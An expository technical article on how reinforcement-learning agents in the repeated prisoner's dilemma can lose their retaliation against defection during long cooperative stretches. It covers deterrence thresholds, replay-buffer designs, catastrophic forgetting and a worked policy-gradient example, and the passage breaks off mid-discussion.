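# How reinforcement learners forget retaliation after cooperation stabilises

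## Retaliation, deterrence and the learners that can lose it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. When two agents train together in a repeated game, each agent's reward depends on the other's behaviour, and each may learn to defect in response to the other's defection.

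Two agents that have both learned to retaliate might settle into cooperation and stay there for several million steps while training continues. If one of them then defects, the other may retaliate, as it would have done early in training, or it may continue cooperating and let the defector keep the gain. Nobody can tell which from the cooperative steps, because neither agent had anything to retaliate against during them.

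### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually study this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the simplest version they use is the donation game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators each earn b − c, and two defectors each earn 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns b and the cooperator earns −c. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* uses this version because it makes results easier to interpret, and most of the paper's findings extend to the general prisoner's dilemma.

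Defecting saves c in the current round whatever the partner does, so both players defect if they play only one round. In a repeated game, a player who defects can lose the partner's future cooperation if the partner's next move depends on the player's current move.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe this dependence with a pair of probabilities (p, q). A player cooperates with probability p (reciprocity) after its partner cooperated, and with probability q (forgiveness) after its partner defected. The difference r = p − q is the player's degree of reciprocity. The table lists the best-known strategies in this notation, with the long-run payoff per round that a partner would earn against each when b = 2 and c = 1.

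| Strategy | (p, q) | r | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always-defect | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, here with q = 0.3 | (1, 0.3) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |

Always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0, and a partner does better by defecting against either of them. Always-defect is harsh, but it doesn't deter defection because it treats the partner the same way whatever the partner does. Retaliation, meaning a response to defection that lowers the partner's payoff, deters defection only to the extent that the agent withholds it from a partner that cooperates.

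### How much retaliation deters

Suppose a player is deciding whether to cooperate once more with a reactive partner. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c but raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round by r. If the partner's cooperation is worth b, the expected gain is br. Cooperating is worthwhile if br exceeds c, so retaliation deters defection only if r exceeds c/b.

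Wolfe and Plotkin reach the same threshold from long-run averages. Let x₁ be the rate at which the first player cooperates and x₂ the rate at which its partner does. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with a probability larger by r₂ after cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. The first player's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁, which works out as

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

The first player controls only x₁, and its payoff is linear in x₁. When r₂ is above c/b, the payoff rises with x₁, so the best reply is to cooperate as often as possible. Below c/b, the payoff falls with x₁, so the best reply is to defect as often as possible. At c/b, the first player's payoff does not depend on x₁. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1 − c/b sits at this threshold, and Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated populations settle there if their members learn at different speeds.

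With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that starts as tit-for-tat has r = 1, and its forgiveness can rise from 0 to 0.5 before defection earns more than cooperation. A permanent defector earns 0.6 per round at q = 0.3, 1 at q = 0.5 and 1.4 at q = 0.7, compared with the 1 it would earn by cooperating. An agent with p near 1 can therefore lose nearly half of its retaliation and still deter defection, while a much smaller drop, from r = 0.55 to r = 0.45, removes deterrence. An agent that cooperates only nine times in ten after cooperation (p = 0.9) reaches the threshold sooner, at q = 0.4.

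The threshold is higher when future rounds count for less. Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round; a learning algorithm's discount factor plays the same role. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, compare a cooperator with a permanent defector when both face a partner that opens with cooperation and plays (1, q). The cooperator earns b − c per round. The defector receives b in the first round and, with probability q, in each later round, for an average of (1 − δ + δq)b per round. Cooperation does better if q < 1 − c/(δb). Since p is 1 here, this is equivalent to r > c/(δb). Comparing the cost and benefit of a single cooperative act gives the same condition for any p, because the benefit br arrives one round later and is worth δbr.

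For b = 2 and c = 1, a δ of 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.56, and a δ of 0.6 raises it to about 0.83. At δ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which only perfect tit-for-tat reaches, and at lower δ no reactive strategy deters defection. The relevant δ is the would-be defector's, since the defector weighs a gain now against a loss later. The same responses can therefore protect an agent against one partner and leave it open to exploitation by another that discounts more steeply.

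The pair (p, q) leaves out the agent's own last move, which some learners use. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that remember both players' moves in the previous round. Under the right starting conditions, these agents learn Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Tit-for-tat is not a stable end point for them. Pavlov retaliates against a partner that defected on it, then offers cooperation again after one round of mutual defection. A single defection against Pavlov gains c at once and loses b − c in the next round, so deterrence requires δ to exceed c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed one half, compared with one third for tit-for-tat. With b = 2 and c = 1, no δ below 1 is enough. For a Pavlov-like agent,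 q averaged over all the partner's defections would therefore be misleading, and the response to look at is the one that follows "I cooperated, my partner defected".

### How the learners learn

Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. With one round of memory there are four situations (the four combinations of last moves) and two actions, hence eight numbers. After each round the agent adjusts one of them:

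Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[reward + δ × the highest Q in the next situation].

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Every entry that the agent did not just use stays the same. Most descriptions leave this second part of the rule implicit, but Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) write it out in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*.

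An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out about the others, so learners also explore. They usually use ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, points out that a constant ε wastes moves on bad actions indefinitely, and that lowering ε to zero over time fixes this. But between two cooperating agents, those wasted moves are the accidental defections that put a partner into a punishment state, a situation in which it would retaliate, so lowering ε to zero also stops these accidents.

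Policy-gradient methods represent the agent's behaviour as a function with adjustable parameters, instead of keeping a table of estimates. Training nudges the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, which in practice makes the actions that preceded high rewards more probable. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the approach to the REINFORCE algorithm, from around 1990. As in Q-learning, each update uses evidence from situations the agent has met.

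A tabular learner stores a separate number for each situation and action, so if nobody defects, its entries for responding to defection do not change. A neural network computes its outputs for all situations from one shared set of weights, so an update after a cooperative round can also change its response to defection, even if nobody has defected for a million steps. When such updates damage what the network learned earlier, machine-learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. It can affect Q-learning with a network (deep Q-learning) as well as policy gradients.

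Learners also differ in which data they train on. An on-policy learner trains only on data from its current or very recent behaviour. Other learners draw batches from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so they can keep training on an old episode of defection and punishment. Deep Q-learning normally comes with a buffer, but the deep Q-learners in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), which play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, discard their transitions after every update. Anyone judging a run therefore has to look up the buffer's settings rather than infer them from the algorithm's name.

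That paper's learners drop old transitions for a sensible reason, to keep the data relevant to how their opponents behave now. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains that a partner that is also learning makes the environment non-stationary from the agent's point of view, so the same action in the same situation no longer brings the same reward. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways algorithms cope with this into five categories, one of which is "forget". If data is judged by its relevance to current behaviour, old punishment episodes are outdated, even though they may be the only data the agent has about defection.

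### Three histories behind the same cooperation

Two agents with p = 1 that start by cooperating earn b − c per round whatever their values of q. Payoffs and cooperation rates therefore don't show whether either agent would retaliate, and at least three different histories can produce the same record of unbroken cooperation.

In one of these histories, the agent never learned to retaliate. Bertrand and colleagues discuss earlier work on Q-learners with no memory, which cannot respond to a partner's last move. These learners have r = 0 by construction, but they can still reach partial cooperation. Agents with memory may also never learn to retaliate. Meylahn and Schäfer's tabular learners remember the last round, but in some games both still play always-cooperate much of the time, mostly where defecting on a cooperator earns little more than cooperating with it.

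In other cases, the agent has a retaliatory response and keeps it. The clearest example is Bertrand and colleagues' proof for agents that do not explore. Once both players cooperate, the only table entry that changes is the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation, so the agents would still defect after a partner's defection. It is a stretch to call this retaliation learned, however, because it is left over from the always-defect values that the agents started with. Both players act from the same table and never explore, so they always make the same move, and neither ever cooperates while the other defects. Bertrand and colleagues' neural-network version is a better example of learning. Its agents begin as defectors, come to cooperate even after a partner's defection, and start to defect in that situation again only at around iteration 6,000.

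Some economists doubt that such responses sustain cooperation at all. Meylahn and Schäfer report that Abada and Lambin, drawing on simulations of pricing algorithms, argue that declining exploration drives the cooperative patterns and that the apparent schemes of reward and punishment may be artefacts of the learning process. Calvano and colleagues, and Klein, had interpreted such schemes as sustaining high prices. The dispute matters more for explaining why two agents cooperate than for judging whether they can be exploited, because what a defector can gain depends on the response it would meet, however that response arose.

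In the remaining history, the agent learned to retaliate and then stopped. Suppose that with b = 2 and c = 1 an agent reaches (1, 0) early on and drifts to (1, 0.8) during a long cooperative stretch. It still earns 1 per round with its partner. A permanent defector would have earned nothing against the early agent but would earn 1.6 per round against the later one. This case is more misleading than never having learned, because the agent would have passed a test for retaliation early in training, and that result would no longer be true.

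Storing estimates in a table prevents one way of losing retaliation, but not others. Meylahn and Schäfer keep exploration constant and follow pairs of learners for 200 million periods, and the pairs never settle permanently. A chance run of experience reverses the order of two estimates in some situation, which changes the strategy, and it may later change back. A tabular agent can therefore also lose retaliation, through bad luck in the punishment state itself.

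Populations that evolve by imitation also lose retaliation, even without a neural network. In the simulations of Glynatsi and colleagues, once everyone plays some version of (1, q), more forgiving variants (those with higher q) spread by neutral drift because they earn the same as everyone else. Behaviour doesn't visibly change until q passes 1 − c/(δb), when defectors can invade. The drift in that model comes from random mutation and copying, so it is weak evidence about which way gradient updates would push q in a trained network. But the simulations do show that the payoffs in a cooperating population will not keep q low.

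## Count the punishment episodes left in the training data

A cooperating agent's training data show whether it is still learning anything about retaliation. Agents learn from transitions, each of which records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. If hardly any of the transitions an agent trains on start in a punishment state, training no longer corrects its response to defection. The response may still survive, depending on how updates made during cooperation change the network's weights, so neither the training data nor the payoffs can show whether the agent would still retaliate.

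### What to log

Labelling transitions is easy because the game records both players' moves. A transition starts in a punishment state if the partner defected in the previous round. The round in which the partner defects usually doesn't qualify, because it starts from mutual cooperation and trains the agent's estimate of what cooperating with a cooperator is worth. The agent responds to the defection in the next round.

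For an agent with one round of memory, a full log has eight counts, one for each entry in its Q-table. A single total would combine different punishment states. If two cooperating Pavlov players have accidents equally often, each agent's total for "my partner defected" is three times its count for "I cooperated, my partner defected", because an accident by either player is followed by a round of mutual defection.

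The actions need separate counts because a Q-learner chooses between them by comparing two estimates, one for each action. Fresh data on one action can't show whether the estimate for the other is still right.

The log should also cover the transitions the agent collects, those in its buffer, and those in its training batches, because the share that involves punishment can differ between them by orders of magnitude.

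### Why the count falls

If a partner explores ε-greedily and defects at rate d when it isn't exploring, it defects on a fraction (1 − ε)d + ε/2 of steps, since half of its random moves are defections. As cooperation stabilises, d falls to zero, leaving only accidental defections on ε/2 of steps. A decaying exploration schedule gradually removes these too, from 0.5% of steps at ε = 0.01 to 0.01% at ε = 0.0002.

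The ε in this formula is the partner's exploration rate. If the partner stops exploring and the agent doesn't, the agent will see defections only when the partner retaliates for the agent's own accidental defections. If the partner has become forgiving, the agent may not see even those. An agent can therefore stop getting punishment data even if its own settings don't change.

The agents' responses also affect the count. Suppose both players have forgiveness q, and each defects by accident with probability e after its partner cooperated, so that p = 1 − e. Each player's long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = q + (1 − e − q)x, and each player therefore defects on a share

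1 − x = e / (e + q)

of rounds. With e at 0.01%, that comes to about 1,000 rounds per million at q = 0.1, 200 at q = 0.5 and 100 at q = 1. An accident between less forgiving players sets off a longer run of defections, and each of these puts somebody in a punishment state. So if q drifts upwards for any reason, the agents collect less data about the response that is drifting. This is a distribution shift in the agents' own experience, and it feeds on itself.

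The feedback can also reverse. Once q is high enough for defection to increase a partner's reward, a partner that discovers this will defect more, and punishment states will return. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, warn of such oscillations between an agent's policy and its stored data when new data always replace the oldest. But a partner that defects once in 10,000 steps has few chances to discover that defection now helps it, so punishment states may take a very long time to return.

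Convergence theory for Q-learning assumes that the learner keeps visiting every pair of situation and action. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) proves that a tabular learner with a replay buffer reaches the correct values if it visits every such pair within some fixed number of steps. If two cooperating agents both explore at ε = 0.0002, the combination "my partner defected, and I then explored the action I normally avoid" comes up about once in 100 million steps. If exploration stops, it may never come up, and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also assumes an unlimited buffer and an environment with fixed rules, but a partner that is still learning changes the environment.

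### First-in-first-out buffers

The usual replay buffer is first-in-first-out, so once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, and 200,000 of them (20%) come from punishment states early in training. The agents then settle into cooperation, and exploration falls until the partner defects on 0.01% of steps. A million steps later, all the old transitions have been replaced, and the buffer holds about 100 punishment transitions.

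A training batch of 256 used to contain about 51 punishment episodes. It now contains 0.0256 on average, or about one in every 39 batches. This 2,000-fold drop is the most abrupt form of replay-buffer drift, and the cooperation rate may hardly move while it happens.

The data are even less varied than those rare appearances suggest. If the learner trains on one batch per step, it draws each transition 256 times on average before the transition leaves the buffer, so it keeps seeing the same hundred examples. If the agent explores as rarely as its partner, the expected number of those examples in which it tries the action it normally avoids is 0.01, so an agent that always retaliates would almost certainly have no stored example of forgiving.

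A larger buffer delays the drop in proportion to its size. There is no standard size, because the effect on performance varies by algorithm. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found that more capacity substantially improved some Q-learning algorithms and did not affect others.

### What narrow buffers did in robot control

Experiments in robot control show what can happen to a network after its data narrow. The agent in these experiments has no partner, and its data narrow as it succeeds and explores less. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) found that training could fail if the samples covered too little of the range of situations and actions. They emphasised "negative experiences" far from the best behaviour. Their later account of this work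 adds that training failed when the data came only from a fixed policy without exploration, even if that policy was good.

de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, then trained a simulated controller to position a steel ball with electromagnets. The buffer held the 10 most recent episodes, and exploration decayed exponentially. Averaged over 30 runs, performance began to fall at around episode 1,500, even on the task the agent was practising.

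Long training alone might have caused this, so they also replaced about half of the incoming experiences with synthetic ones from random situations and actions. This largely prevented the loss, which suggests that narrow data caused it. By episode 2,000, an ordinary first-in-first-out buffer held only samples close to the ball's starting position, although the agent had explored much of the track earlier.

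The closest parallel to lost retaliation is a pendulum task in de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must swing it to build momentum. Bringing it up clockwise or anticlockwise earns the same reward. The replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes.

In the run that the paper illustrates, the network could swing the pendulum up in either direction at episode 100, with a preference for one. It kept to that direction for the next 300 episodes, and the buffer held less and less experience of the other. By episode 390, updates that refined the preferred swing had erased the other one. Exploration noise was not due to reach its minimum, 10% of the initial level, until episode 500. The damage became visible only after the preferred direction had flipped several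 times, and at episode 507 the agent could no longer balance the pendulum.

That is a single illustrative run. Averages over 50 runs confirm that the first-in-first-out buffer did much worse on the pendulum than a method that stored everything, but they don't show how often a network lost one direction.

Narrow data sometimes helped. On the 2018 version of the steel-ball task, a small buffer of recent experience beat every alternative at the standard control rate of 50 decisions per second, but came last at 200. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that at the standard rate the network needed all its accuracy for the situations it actually visited.

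The effect of more varied data also depended on the algorithm. Most of these experiments used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value, and on the pendulum it benefited from more varied data. Deep Q-learning, which is closer to what agents in repeated games often use, seemed to do worse with such data, probably because a Q-learner only has to rank the best action highest in the situations it meets. But the score measured performance on the usual task. A similar score would not fall if a cooperating agent responded wrongly to defection, so tuning a buffer for average reward could raise the score even as the agent lost its ability to retaliate.

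### Reservoirs and other ways to keep old data

A reservoir buffer holds a uniform random sample of the whole history. Once a buffer of capacity C is full, transition number i enters it with probability C/i and replaces a randomly chosen one. After t steps, every past transition therefore has a probability of C/t of being in the buffer, however old it is (Isele and Cosgun, 2018, *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*).

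In the earlier example, 1 million early steps are followed by 9 million cooperative ones. The history contains 200,000 punishment transitions from the early phase and about 900 from later accidents, or roughly 2% of the 10 million. The reservoir holds the same share, about 20,000 transitions in total and 5 per batch. The table shows later counts for both buffers.

| Total steps | First-in-first-out: stored | Per batch of 256 | Reservoir: stored | Per batch of 256 |
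|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 51 | 200,000 | 51 |
| 2 million | 100 | 0.026 | 100,000 | 26 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.026 | 20,000 | 5.1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.026 | 2,100 | 0.54 |

The share of punishment transitions in the reservoir keeps falling as cooperative steps dilute it. It drops below one per batch after about 52 million steps and eventually approaches the same 0.01%. Storing every transition and sampling uniformly gives the same shares, so unlimited memory would not stop the dilution either.

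A setting called "random replacement" may instead mean that the buffer always accepts the new transition and overwrites a random old one. An old transition then survives n further steps with probability about e^(−n/C). After 9 million cooperative steps, only about 25 of the original 200,000 punishment transitions would be left, plus about 100 recent ones. Anyone who mistakes this setting for a reservoir would overestimate the count more than a hundredfold.

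Random replacement can also destabilise training. When Wang and Ueda used it with a standard deep Q-learner on the video game Space Invaders, the learner's loss diverged. The loss stayed stable with a buffer a tenth of the size, but the learner did not benefit from the change.

True reservoirs have worked better. On the pendulum task, de Bruin and colleagues found that a reservoir of 10,000 transitions (50 episodes out of 3,000) worked as well as storing everything. They also warn that too small a reservoir can settle on an early sample and no longer reflect current behaviour. In a repeated game, part of that sample would describe a partner whose behaviour has since changed.

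Isele and Cosgun compared four rules for choosing which experiences to keep while a network learned several tasks in sequence, including driving through different road intersections. Matching the overall distribution of past experience, using a form of reservoir sampling, worked best in every domain and prevented catastrophic forgetting. But when the tasks with less training were the more important ones, it helped to keep experiences that covered the range of situations as widely as possible. Retaliation seems to fit this case, since punishment states are rare and mistakes in them do a lot of harm.

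### Prioritised and recency-weighted sampling

Some learners leave the buffer's contents alone and change how often they draw each transition. Prioritised replay favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. In the version that de Bruin and colleagues tested, the sampler ranks transitions from the largest error to the smallest and draws transition i with probability

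P(i) = (1/rank(i))^α / Σⱼ (1/rank(j))^α, with α = 0.7.

The turned-over buffer holds 100 punishment transitions in a million. If they have the 100 largest errors, they make up about 5% of draws under prioritised replay, or 13 per batch, compared with 0.0256 under uniform sampling. If the agent predicts them well and they have the 100 smallest errors, they appear in only about one batch in 130, which is less often than under uniform sampling. Prioritised replay therefore helps most when the agent's estimates in punishment states are already wrong.

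The correction can come late, because the sampler recalculates a transition's error only when it draws that transition. If an estimate gets worse while its transition is ranked last, the learner takes about 13,000 batches on average to draw that transition again. By then, a first-in-first-out buffer may have discarded it.

Counting draws can also mislead, because many implementations multiply each update by an importance weight, (1/(C·P(i)))^β, to offset the uneven sampling. At β = 1 the weights, on average, cancel the priorities exactly, so the 13 punishment transitions in a batch carry the same total weight as 0.0256 transitions did under uniform sampling. When De Bruin and colleagues used these weights, they raised β from 0.5 to 1 during a run, so the weighted share is the one to log.

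If temporal-difference error is instead used to decide what to discard, the buffer may delete a punishment transition because the agent currently predicts it well, and cannot recover it if the prediction later gets worse. In the 2016 steel-ball experiments of de Bruin and colleagues, this rule did worse than first-in-first-out. In the 2018 experiments, it performed at or near the top on six simulated robot tasks, but those runs kept exploration constant.

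Recent work on sampling efficiency favours newer data. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) identify three factors that affect whether non-uniform sampling helps: how recent the sampled transitions are on average, how evenly the sampler spreads its draws, and the "replay volume", the number of transitions replayed per step of experience. Their sampler draws the transition at position i in a buffer of capacity N, counted from the oldest, with probability proportional to 2^(αi/(N − 1)). They set α to 10, so in a full buffer the newest transition is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest.

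Experiments on 13 simulated humanoid tasks varied the number of updates per step from 2 down to 1/16 and, separately, the batch size from 256 down to 16. Recency weighting made little difference at high replay volume but helped more as the volume fell. With an algorithm built for massively parallel simulation, recency weighting sped up learning by up to 1.35 times on 29 tasks, while prioritised replay did about as well as uniform sampling. On 20 tasks at a high replay volume, the gain from recency weighting was only 1.2%.

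In another comparison, a uniformly sampled buffer of about 300,000 transitions outperformed one that held a million. Korniak and colleagues attribute this to the smaller buffer's more recent data. They also compared three samplers matched for average recency, and the one that spread its draws most evenly did best.

These experiments measured how quickly single agents learned continuous control, not whether they forgot responses they no longer used. For retaliation, the sampler's drawback is that it rarely draws the older transitions, which include the punishment episodes. Halfway through the turnover in the earlier example, the older half of the buffer still comes from the early phase, and uniform sampling gives about 26 punishment transitions per batch. With α = 10, the older half receives 3% of the draws, which leaves about 1.6 per batch. Counting the punishment transitions in the buffer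 would not reveal this drop.

### On-policy learners

An on-policy learner that collects 2,048 steps per round and discards them after updating has about 410 punishment transitions per round while the partner defects on 20% of steps. Once the defection rate falls to 0.01%, about four rounds in five contain none. Averaged over a long period, the share is 0.01%, the same as in a first-in-first-out buffer whose old contents have all been replaced, but the on-policy learner gets there in the next round instead of after a million steps.

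The same is true of deep Q-learners without a buffer, such as those in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*.

Many on-policy agents have no ε. They sample actions from their policy, so the probability of an accidental defection depends on the current policy. As training pushes the probability of cooperation towards 1, these accidents disappear without a schedule, unless the designers add a reward for randomness. The partner's probability of defecting after mutual cooperation is therefore worth logging alongside the counts.

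A count of zero in a single round means little when the expected count is 0.2. If a log shows no punishment states in n independent steps, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A log of 30,000 steps without a punishment state is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.01%, and ruling out rates above 0.001% takes about 300,000 such steps.

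## Work out whether cooperative updates can overwrite retaliation

A neural network uses shared weights to respond to cooperation and defection, so updates after cooperative rounds can also change its response to defection. The size of the change depends partly on how the network represents the partner's last move.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with an experiment on simple sums, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, and to 1% by the tenth. By the fifteenth trial, the network got none of the old sums right.

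People forget too, but more slowly. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

French traces the network's collapse to its single set of shared weights. Sharing these weights also lets a network generalise, so that training on some inputs improves its output for similar ones. The more the network's internal representations of two inputs overlap, the more training on one disturbs its output for the other. Networks designed to reduce this overlap forget less but tend to generalise worse. In a repeated game, the inputs for "my partner cooperated" and "my partner defected" may differ in a single value, so a network may well represent them similarly even though a retaliator has to respond to them differently.

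A network that fails every old item may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old items, and often it relearned them very quickly. Later work found cases where it didn't. Even quick relearning would be of limited help to a cooperating agent, because the agent would need new punishment episodes to relearn from, and its partner would gain from defecting in the meantime.

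Reinforcement learning makes forgetting more likely because consecutive experiences resemble each other. Hafez, Immisch and colleagues (2023), in *Map-based experience replay*, point out that an agent can keep predicting accurately by continually adjusting to its immediate surroundings while it forgets older experience. During long stretches of mutual cooperation, consecutive experiences are extremely similar.

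### How an update carries over to another situation

Suppose a network outputs the log-odds of cooperating, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of defecting. Its output is f(C) when the partner has just cooperated and f(D) when the partner has just defected. Reciprocity p depends only on f(C) and forgiveness q only on f(D), but both outputs come from the same weights w.

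The gradient ∇f(C) lists how much f(C) changes per unit change in each weight. After a cooperative round, a plain gradient step changes the weights by

Δw = αg∇f(C),

where α is the learning rate and g is the learning signal, which is positive if the evidence favours cooperating. If the step is small, the outputs change to first order by

Δf(C) ≈ αg ∇f(C)·∇f(C)

Δf(D) ≈ αg ∇f(D)·∇f(C).

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Dividing the second change by the first gives the carry-over,

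κ = ∇f(D)·∇f(C) / ∇f(C)·∇f(C).

If κ is 0.5, every increase in the log-odds of cooperating after cooperation raises the log-odds of cooperating after defection by half as much. If κ is negative, learning to cooperate with cooperators makes the agent retaliate more. A network therefore won't necessarily forget retaliation, even if punishment states never appear in its data.

In a tabular learner, f(C) and f(D) depend on different parameters, so the inner product is zero and the unvisited entry doesn't change. The main exception is weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. In a table of log-odds, it would slowly move an unvisited response towards cooperating half the time.

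For a deep Q-learner, f(D) is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, and the learning signal is the error in the value just updated. Once the network predicts the payoffs from cooperation well, these errors average about zero, so they can still shift f(D) but no longer push it steadily in one direction. Policy-gradient updates, however, keep pushing a learner towards cooperation for as long as cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting.

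Anyone with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's parameters, can calculate κ by computing the gradient of the log-odds in each of the two situations and taking the inner product. The result can mislead if the run used Adam or a similar optimiser, because these rescale the step for each weight. A safer test is to copy the network and the optimiser's state, apply one of the run's ordinary updates using a batch without punishment states, and compare f(D) before and after.

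*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" to mean changes in a network's output for situations outside the training batch. It describes churn in an agent's value estimates and in its policy as feeding into each other, so an actor-critic agent can lose a response through changes in either network.

Both calculations describe a single step from a single set of weights. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts earlier learning. A κ near zero at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next million steps, so the calculation is worth repeating at several checkpoints.

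### A worked example

The following illustration uses the simplest policy that can retaliate and still share a parameter between the two situations. Its log-odds of cooperating are

w₀ + w₁d,

where d is 0 after the partner cooperated and 1 after it defected. Suppose early training has set w₀ to 4 and w₁ to −8. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.98 after cooperation and 0.02 after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat.

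After a cooperative round, d is 0, so the gradient for w₁ is zero and the update changes only w₀. But w₀ also counts in full after a defection, so κ is 1. The table shows what happens as cooperative updates raise w₀ and leave w₁ at −8. The last column gives the long-run share of rounds in which each of two identical agents would cooperate with the other.

| w₀ | p | q | r | p(1 − p) | Cooperation between two copies |
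|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.0177 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0025 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.50 | just under 0.50 | 0.0003 | 99.9% |

By the last row, r is just below the deterrence threshold of 0.5 for b = 2 and c = 1, so defecting against this agent earns a slightly higher payoff than cooperating. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is higher, and the agent crosses it when w₀ is about 7.8.

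The cooperation rate in the last column rises with w₀, which would look like good news to anyone watching the run. At w₀ = 4, both learners play almost exactly tit-for-tat, so accidental defections set off long chains of retaliation and they cooperate only half the time. Cooperation improves as they become more forgiving, and by w₀ = 6 it has almost no room left to rise. Between w₀ = 6 and w₀ = 8, the cooperation rate rises by two percentage points while r falls from 0.88 to the threshold.

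The drift slows as p approaches 1. After a cooperative round, a policy-gradient learner raises w₀ by kp(1 − p) on average, where k is the learning rate times the advantage of cooperating over defecting. Between w₀ = 4 and w₀ = 8, p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of about 50. If k stays at 0.01, w₀ takes about 35,000 updates to go from 4 to 6 and another 258,000 to go from 6 to 8.

The agent still loses its retaliation, even though the drift slows. The odds of cooperating after cooperation are e^w₀, and each update raises them by kp², which is close to k. The odds of forgiving a defection are always e⁻⁸ times those odds, so they also grow at a nearly constant rate. After another 2.4 million updates, q would reach 0.9.

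These figures assume that the advantage of cooperating stays the same, which requires a partner that keeps retaliating. Against a reactive partner with degree of reciprocity r, the advantage is proportional to δbr − c. If both agents drift, each one's advantage shrinks as the other becomes more forgiving, and it reaches zero at the deterrence threshold. Below the threshold the advantage is negative, so updates after cooperation lower both p and q. Two identical agents with accurate estimates would therefore drift to the threshold and stay there. But an agent's only evidence of what it would earn by defecting on a cooperator comes from its own accidental defections, so its estimate may lag behind the partner's current response and let both agents drift further. If only one agent drifts, its partner's retaliation keeps the advantage positive, so the drift does not stop at the threshold.

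The example also omits the updates that follow the partner's rare defections, which can be large. At w₀ = 8, q(1 − q) is 0.25, so for the same advantage, one round in a punishment state produces an update about 750 times as large as one cooperative round. These updates may strengthen retaliation if the partner keeps defecting, or weaken it if the partner reciprocates and so rewards forgiveness.

### The same policy with a different input

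How much carries over depends on details unrelated to the game, such as how the programmer codes the partner's last move. Coding it as −1 for cooperation and 1 for defection, instead of 0 and 1, doesn't change which behaviours the policy can express. But the two gradients become (1, −1) and (1, 1). Their inner product is zero, so updates after cooperation don't change the response to defection.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) tests a policy of almost this form. The agent walks along a corridor to fetch an apple, then walks back. It earns 1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes a single number, −z on the way out and z on the way back. Its log-odds of moving right are a weight times this number, plus a constant bias.

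Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the agent only on the way back from the apple, where it should move left. They then started it at home, so it had to learn to move right before it could use what it already knew. When the apple was farther away, the agent went longer without reaching the return leg and forgot more of how to walk back.

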